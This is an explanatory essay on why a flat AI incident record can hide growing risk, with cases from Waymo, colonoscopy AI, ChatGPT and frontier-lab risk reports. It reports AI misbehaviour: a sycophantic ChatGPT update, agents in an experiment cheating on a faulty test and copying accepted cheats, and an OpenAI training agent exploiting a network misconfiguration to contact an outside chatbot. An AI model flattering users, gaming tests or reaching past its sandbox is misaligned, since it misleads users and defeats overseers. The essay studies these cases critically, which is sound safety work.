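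Thirteen Waymo cars drove into closed or active construction zones on freeways between 11 April and 18 May, including seven on a single day in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo stopped freeway driving after the last of these incidents, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. Both recalls cover software going back to March 2022, so these look more like old weaknesses that only certain conditions exposed, as on the Qantas flight.

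### Stalled cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car would first send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

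*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) collects the figures. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, and they stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. The car eventually drove on in 96 per cent of these cases, but staff may have had to retrieve it by hand in up to 64 others. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, about four or five for every long stoppage, though some stoppages may have happened elsewhere.

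A check that works for years can break down within an hour. Suppose 20 assistants each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Cars wait only briefly at 35 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten cars a minute, and after 20 minutes 200 cars are standing in the street, even though each car still requests help as rarely as the designers intended. Waymo's account to city supervisors fits this pattern. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its cars handled the early part of the outage without much difficulty, and the requests built up towards the evening.

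The delays affected people who had never chosen to ride in a driverless car. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The incident was a warning about the support system, as the earlier probe blockages had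 been about crews. But the cars' design also contributed, because it made hundreds of cars depend on the same small group of people at once.

The failure came late because conditions had changed. Waymo had kept a procedure from its early days while its fleet grew, and the small outages in between had made the procedure look sound. Mileage was almost no evidence that it was, since ten cars driving for ten years can cover as many miles as a hundred cars driving for one, but only the larger fleet could overwhelm the assistants in a single evening. A count of large outages, which would have been close to zero, would have been a better measure of exposure.

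As with Flight 447's three probes in one cloud, a single cause defeated safeguards that the designers may have thought of as separate. Unlike an airliner, however, a driverless car that is unsure can usually stop. This is a safe response for a single car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city's streets. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some of the robotaxis blocked others. Clearing them may be difficult if the remote staff deal with each car without considering the rest.

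Waymo apologised at a city hearing, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The company began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer checks. This removes some of the requests, but also some of the caution the checks provided. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency plans. San Francisco wanted more, and asked state regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets and to test those plans with the city.

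### Colonoscopy without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a small camera to search the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer if they aren't removed. AI tools can analyze the video and draw a box around possible growths. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

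Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked what happens to this rate when doctors who have become used to such a tool work without it. They looked back at four Polish centres and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The numbers appear in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning:

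| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of six percentage points, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Other changes between the two periods are harder to rule out, because the study did not assign doctors at random to work with or without the tool. Differences in the patients, the season or an existing trend could have lowered the rate. The patients' age and sex do not seem to explain the fall. The odds of finding an adenoma were about 27 per cent lower in the second period (odds ratio 0.73), and about 31 per cent lower after adjustment for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). The adjustment could not account for factors the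 researchers had not measured.

The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. This may be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a more ordinary one in the next, whatever tools it uses. That would not explain the fall in all four centres combined, unless the whole group had started from an unusually good period.

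A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
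|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside this range, so the trial is fairly good evidence against a lasting loss of that size, at least for polyps of five millimetres or more. Three of the six experienced doctors did worse after the AI phase and three did better, as one might expect if the AI phase had little lasting effect.

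Both studies may still be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors used AI in some examinations but not others during the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths, so a habit of waiting for its marks could explain a temporary loss. It may also matter that AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, which gave them little reason to rely on it.

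Other evidence points away from a general loss of skill. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held up after hospitals introduced it, though doctors may have improved with time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reported better later results among those who had trained with AI. The loss reported in Poland is therefore a reason to keep measuring but not yet an established effect.

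If the decline is real, it appeared late because the doctors had changed, not because the AI had malfunctioned. A hospital that looked only at examinations with AI would not have noticed it. This resembles the concern about pilots' manual flying skills, but the pilots in those accidents had hardly ever flown by hand in cruise, while these doctors had done thousands of examinations. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill through lack of practice, so a change in attention seems more likely. No alarm sounds when a doctor misses an adenoma. The patient may go home reassured and learn of a cancer years later, and by then nobody may connect it with the AI.

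### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by spring 2025 about 500 million people were using it every week. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then its standard model, and ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering. It praised poor ideas, but OpenAI was more worried that it also endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

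OpenAI explained the cause a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Part of training a model is scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the company thought the new score had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Several other changes in the update had each looked useful when tested separately.

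The update had passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update based on the evaluations and the user trial. Users complained within days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began to restore the earlier version the next day. It later said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when they were hard to measure.

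As with the A320, the program had changed, and restoring the previous version solved the problem. But many users liked ChatGPT's flattery, whereas no pilot would have liked the L104 software pitching the nose down. A trial that measures approval can favour this kind of fault, so a longer trial with more users might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

The harm done by the update is also much harder to estimate than the harm done by an aircraft that dives, which leaves injured passengers and a flight recording. Bad advice from a flattering chatbot leads to private decisions, some of which the person would have made anyway. Three days of use by hundreds of millions of people may have done a good deal of harm without producing any single event that an investigator could examine.

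### Safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". As an example, it said ChatGPT might correctly point a user who mentioned thoughts of suicide to a helpline at first, but after many messages might give an answer that broke its safeguards. OpenAI published the statement on the day that the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT.

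Some increase in failures is bound to come with length, even if the model never gets worse. If each reply has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance of at least one such reply in n replies is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each reply independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent in a conversation of ten replies and 18 per cent in one of 200. OpenAI described a worse case, in which the chance per reply rises as the conversation goes on. A test made up of single questions would detect neither effect, so it could measure the failure rate for the first reply accurately and still badly underestimate the risk to people who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

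The failures probably appeared late because the conditions of use had moved away from the conditions of testing. At launch, ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words of a conversation, and later models could take in many times more. People also came to use it for companionship and personal advice, which encourages long conversations. The icing tests for the speed probes left a similar gap between testing and use. OpenAI did not publish failure rates by conversation length, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weakness had grown or had been there from the beginning.

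The comparison with aircraft fails because a control law is a fixed rule. Under normal law, the same stick movement in the same flight condition gives the same response in the tenth hour as in the first. A chatbot's reply depends on everything the user and the model have already written, so every long conversation puts it in a state that no tester has seen. Counting conversations is therefore a poor way to measure ChatGPT's exposure without also recording their length. OpenAI said it was working to make the safeguards work reliably in long exchanges and across several conversations with the same person.

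### An experiment with teams of AI agents

AI agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by writing and running code, and companies increasingly let them work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents to test whether such agents pick up cheating from one another. The results come from experiments rather than from agents in service, and they don't measure how often agents cheat in real companies.

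The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code designed to pass that test, which its instructions forbade. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same models in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' code, marked as accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if it had not. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that could see only honest work.

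The contrast with agents working alone is a little smaller than it looks, because the team's instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid told single agents the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do so. Even with that sentence in place, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent in one model, from 9 to 86 per cent in another and from 17 to 58 per cent in a third. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found more copying in an earlier Claude model than in its rival from OpenAI.

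Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. This suggests that agents took the example as a method as well as permission, since every correct solution failed the faulty test and the cheat contained code that passed. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, most agents cheated despite a warning.

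Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent in each network that always cheated. In the first round after that, 11 per cent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while the others cheated 2 per cent of the time. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a different experiment, however, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation.

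In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so a sceptic could object that it might hardly ever arise by itself. In a large team it probably would. When he gave agents in teams of 256 an empty record, two of 159 cheated, or about 1.3 per cent. If agents cheat independently at that rate, the chance that at least one in a full team of 256 will do so is

1 − (1 − 2/159)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.96

A behaviour that is rare in each agent can therefore be almost certain to appear somewhere in the team, and the other agents may then copy it. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so it is unclear whether other kinds of rule-breaking spread as easily.

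A company could see this as a late-appearing failure if it used a model alone for a year, found little cheating and then put the same model to work in teams. Only the conditions would have changed. In Vaid's teams, one agent's failure made the next agent more likely to fail, so an estimate that treats failures as independent would understate the chance of many agents failing together. Aviation has no close equivalent, because one aircraft's failure does not make the next aircraft more likely to fail.

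## When a steady record supports calling an AI system's risk stable

If a system has had about the same rate of incidents for years, people often conclude that its risk is stable. For an AI service this can be a sound inference, but it depends on five premises:

- The system is the same one that built up the record.
- People use it for the same things and in the same surroundings.
- They can still take over when it fails.
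- Someone counts incidents and near misses in the same way as before.
- The record covers enough use for the severity of the harm in question.

The expected harm in a year is

H = N·f·(1 − c)·s

where N is the number of uses, f the chance that a use goes wrong, c the share of failures that people catch in time, and s the average harm from a failure that nobody catches. An incident rate estimates f. It gives no information about c or s, and because it is a rate per use, it also hides any growth in N.

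### How harm grows while the incident rate stays flat

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI service to draft medication orders, and one draft in 10,000 contains a dangerous error. Staff check a million drafts a month and catch 90 per cent of the errors. Some years later the service writes two million drafts a month, and the staff, who are less practised by then, catch only 45 per cent.

| Per month | Before | After |
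|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Errors | 100 | 200 |
| Errors per 10,000 drafts | 1 | 1 |
| Errors that staff catch | 90 | 90 |
| Errors that reach a patient | 10 | 110 |

The error rate stays flat because errors and drafts have both doubled and an error counts whether or not anyone catches it. But eleven times as many errors now reach patients. Doubled use accounts for a factor of two, and weaker checking for a factor of 5.5.

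The hospitals would know even less if they relied on staff to report errors, because staff can report only the errors they notice. Staff would file 90 reports a month in both periods, but the number of reports per draft would fall by half, so a manager could easily conclude that the service had become safer.

If staff catch a share c of the errors at first, doubling the use and halving that share multiplies the harm by

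(2 − c)/(1 − c)

This figure is 3 if staff initially catch half of the errors, and 11 if they initially catch 90 per cent. The better people are at catching errors, the more a small decline matters. For example, a drop from 99 to 98 per cent doubles the harm per draft because twice as many errors get through.

### Is it still the same system?

AI companies replace their models often, and between releases they can change a model's instructions, safety filters and tools. They still use the record of earlier models as evidence about new ones. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that a model is unlikely to have harmful aims its developers have not noticed, partly on the basis of experience with earlier models. That experience is reasonable evidence if the new model resembles the old ones, but the report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies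 "might change suddenly with scale".

Public release dates are a poor guide to when a system changed, because a company can use a model heavily for some time before releasing it, and some models are never released. An outside evaluation of Anthropic instead used the day each model became available to most employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

To check this premise, a company needs a dated log of every change to the model, its instructions, filters and tools. It can then publish each version's failure rate and amount of use. It can also run every version on the same test tasks, which may reveal a change before users notice it. This works less well if the model can tell it is being tested, another limitation that Anthropic lists.

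### Changes in use

OpenAI considers the danger from a model to change greatly when employees start using it for ordinary work, even if the model itself stays the same, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. During research, its models run in sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what they can reach. In ordinary work, a model gains access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company systems. Researchers may also use models on a much larger scale than the public does. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. A good record for single agents would have been weak evidence about a team of that size.

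Medical devices provide some evidence of how much the way people use AI matters. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. For 31 of them, someone had reported a usage problem, such as people not using the software as its manufacturer expected. Manufacturers recalled 12 of those 31 (39 per cent), compared with under 4 per cent of the others.

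Usage problems were associated with a recall rate about 3.3 times as high, after adjustment for other features of the devices. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The study also does not show that use had changed after authorisation, because some people may have misused the devices from the start.

A company can check for changes in use by measuring the failure rate for each kind of use and tracking how common each kind is. Suppose one in 10,000 short conversations goes wrong, and long ones go wrong ten times as often. If the share of long conversations rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the overall failure rate nearly doubles, from 1.9 to 3.7 per 10,000, although the model has not changed. For an AI agent, the company would also need to separate uses by the tools the agent can operate and the number of other agents it works with.

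### Can people still take over?

Taking over can mean stopping an AI system or doing its work without it. OpenAI has published some figures on how long stopping can take. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours.

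OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researchers' own programs have no stop function. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide to give the order. The published times do not show how much of the two and a half hours in September was spent deciding to stop the job and how much was spent stopping it.

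A stop button also does not help the people who need the work done, as when Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco power cut. The evidence on doctors' skills is mixed, so a hospital would have to measure the skills of its own doctors.

It could do this by withholding the AI from a random selection of examinations and comparing the results over time. It would need about 820 such examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the one reported in Poland. A large hospital could manage that, but a small clinic would have to pool its results with others. The experiments on surprised pilots suggest that unannounced drills are a better test for emergencies.

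### Are people counting the same things?

The number of recorded AI incidents depends heavily on what people decide to record. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and hazards. One of its entries, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), was added because a company published a risk assessment. If more companies publish such reports, the count could rise even if their systems cause no more harm.

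OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, and its staff search for misbehaviour without waiting for someone to report it. This is good practice, but it will also raise the number of known incidents. A gap in detection lowers that number. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

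In the study by Ren and colleagues, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either the FDA's adverse event database or the safety notices of 18 European countries. Some reports may exist under other product names, but anyone relying only on matching reports would have seen no problem with about half of the recalled devices. Some harm may never be recorded at all. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the great majority of cleared devices have no linked study of patient outcomes, and without one a missed diagnosis can look like the ordinary course of an illness.

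Two independent ways of finding failures can give an estimate of how many both have missed. If automatic monitoring finds n₁ failures, users report n₂, and m appear in both lists, the total is roughly

n₁·n₂/m

If monitoring finds 80 failures, users report 50, and 20 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 200 (80 × 50 ÷ 20), of which only 110 are known. The true total is higher if monitoring and users tend to miss the same hard-to-notice failures. A company that repeats this estimate every few months can see whether a steady count of known failures comes from a steady total or from a change in its ability to find them. When it adopts a new definition of an incident, it should also keep counting by the old one for a while.

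### Enough use for the severity

By the 3/T rule, a harm that is absent from the record could still occur about three times in the same amount of further use. That is reassuring if the harm is a badly written letter, but much less so if it is a death.

Waymo's 270 million miles are plenty for comparing its injury rate with that of human drivers, but only just enough for comparing death rates. There is roughly one death per 80 million miles on American roads, so human drivers would have had three or four over that distance.

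Before relying on an AI system's record, a company should therefore state which harm it means, how often it could accept that harm, and how many uses could have led to it. No record will be long enough for the worst harms, so the company needs other evidence for those. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. It concedes that these safety arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complex behaviour.

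### Early recalls of medical AI

Many AI failures appear early. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's recall database. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, 79 of which (43 per cent) came within 12 months of clearance. That was about double the rate for all devices cleared by the FDA's usual route, under which a manufacturer must show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but need not test it prospectively on people.

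The study also found that 96.6 per cent of devices had not been recalled after one year, 93.5 per cent after three and 91.8 per cent after five. About 3.4 per cent of devices were therefore first recalled in their first year. The rate fell to about 1.6 per cent a year over the next two years and 0.9 per cent a year over the two after that, so a device that has gone several years without a recall deserves some trust.

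But those same figures imply that nearly 60 per cent of the devices recalled within five years were first recalled after their first year. The study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls and followed devices cleared after 2022 only briefly, so it may miss some later problems. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, which suggests that better testing before sale would have found some of the early faults. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would deal with early failures, and requiring repeated renewal would also give regulators a chance to find late ones.

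### Faster correction and shared failure

Another argument for trusting a steady record is that AI companies can see and correct failures much faster than aircraft makers can. In September, OpenAI's monitoring caught the agent within 15 minutes, whereas Airbus took 29 days to alert airlines after the JetBlue dive. A company that runs an online service can log almost every use and restore an earlier version for everyone without any physical repairs.

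This advantage depends on someone looking for the right thing. Anthropic monitors its models closely, yet its classifier gap lasted eleven months. AI inside medical equipment may also take much longer to correct than an online service. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues studied, 108 were still open when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. In some of these cases, the manufacturer may have fixed the device but not yet completed the formalities.

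A widely shared model can also do a lot of harm even if a fault is corrected quickly. If a fault harms someone in one of every million uses and the service has 100 million uses a day, it will harm 300 people in three days. A local program with the same fault and 1,000 uses a day would take about 800 years to harm as many.

Sharing a model also makes its record less informative. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious software failure on any day. If every hospital runs its own program, about one of them fails each day, and they record about 90 failures in 90 days. If they all use one model that fails everywhere at once, the average number of failures is the same, but there is a 91 per cent chance of no failures in those 90 days. The shared model would probably have the cleaner record until its first failure, which would affect all 1,000 hospitals.

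The 1,000 hospitals depend on the same model, so they do not test it independently for a fault that strikes all of them on the same day. Those 90 days without a failure count as only 90 trials for such a fault, and the upper bound on its daily risk is about one in 30. A manager who counted the same days as 90,000 hospital-days might put the daily risk at no more than one in 30,000, which the record does not support for this kind of fault.

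### Rules that require a new assessment

Regulators and companies have begun to set points at which someone must assess an AI system again.

| Rule | What prompts a new assessment | What may change without one |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change-control plan | A significant change to the device that the plan does not cover | Doctors' habits and their skill without the AI |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification; the provider also has to monitor the system in use | Users' skills, unless the monitoring covers them |
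| OpenAI's stages | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release | The scale and kind of public use, though monitoring continues |

Normally, the manufacturer of a medical device in the United States needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a change-control plan, the manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and what effects it expects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA completed its guidance on these plans in December 2024 as part of an effort to simplify approval. TechTarget describes the guidance as non-binding recommendations. The plans are a sensible way to handle frequent updates, but they mainly address changes to the product.

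The EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and education, to actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. Under the 2024 text, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

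Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of these models must assess severe risks and track serious incidents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet these duties. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must update its assessment if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and it reviews the framework at least every 12 months.

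OpenAI described its own review points on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Before staff can use the model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, the company adds tests, including some by outsiders for its most capable models, and reviews the warnings that monitoring produced during staff use.

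Such a review can stop a model's release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But the company sets these standards itself and judges whether it has met them. A model that is already public also does not go through another review when its use doubles.

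None of these three sets of rules requires regular tests of whether users can still do the work without the AI. The EU Act comes closest, since it requires oversight by people with suitable training. But trained people may still lose the skill, and in the medication example that loss did more damage than the growth in use.

### An assessment disputed within three months

Even a recent assessment can be disputed. Anthropic's report of August 14, 2026, covers February to July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It kept its estimate of the risk from automated AI research at "low".

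That second rating concerned the possibility that AI would speed up the development of more powerful AI beyond people's ability to keep it safe. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches the threshold if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. According to SiliconANGLE, the August report judged that this had not happened, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

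On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had seen a private version of the report that expressed less certainty. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in that version and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

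The disagreement was over a very small difference in a very uncertain number. In a parallel study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that progress had about doubled by October. Most of the team held this view but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A measurement that rough cannot show whether the company was above or below a factor of two in July. The wording therefore mattered a good deal, much as the choice between "major" and "hazardous" had for the speed probes. Readers would have taken "about two" to mean that the threshold was close, while "not yet" suggested that it was still some way off.

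Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had also become less useful because models already scored near the maximum. A much more capable later model could still get almost the same score, so flat scores are no evidence that capability has stopped growing. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since its previous report, which makes the two assessments harder to compare.

METR's review relied on records and interviews and did not include tests of the unreleased models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasons for questioning the assessment.

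Anthropic's public position of "not yet" lasted 88 days. In early November, it said in a filing for a sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.
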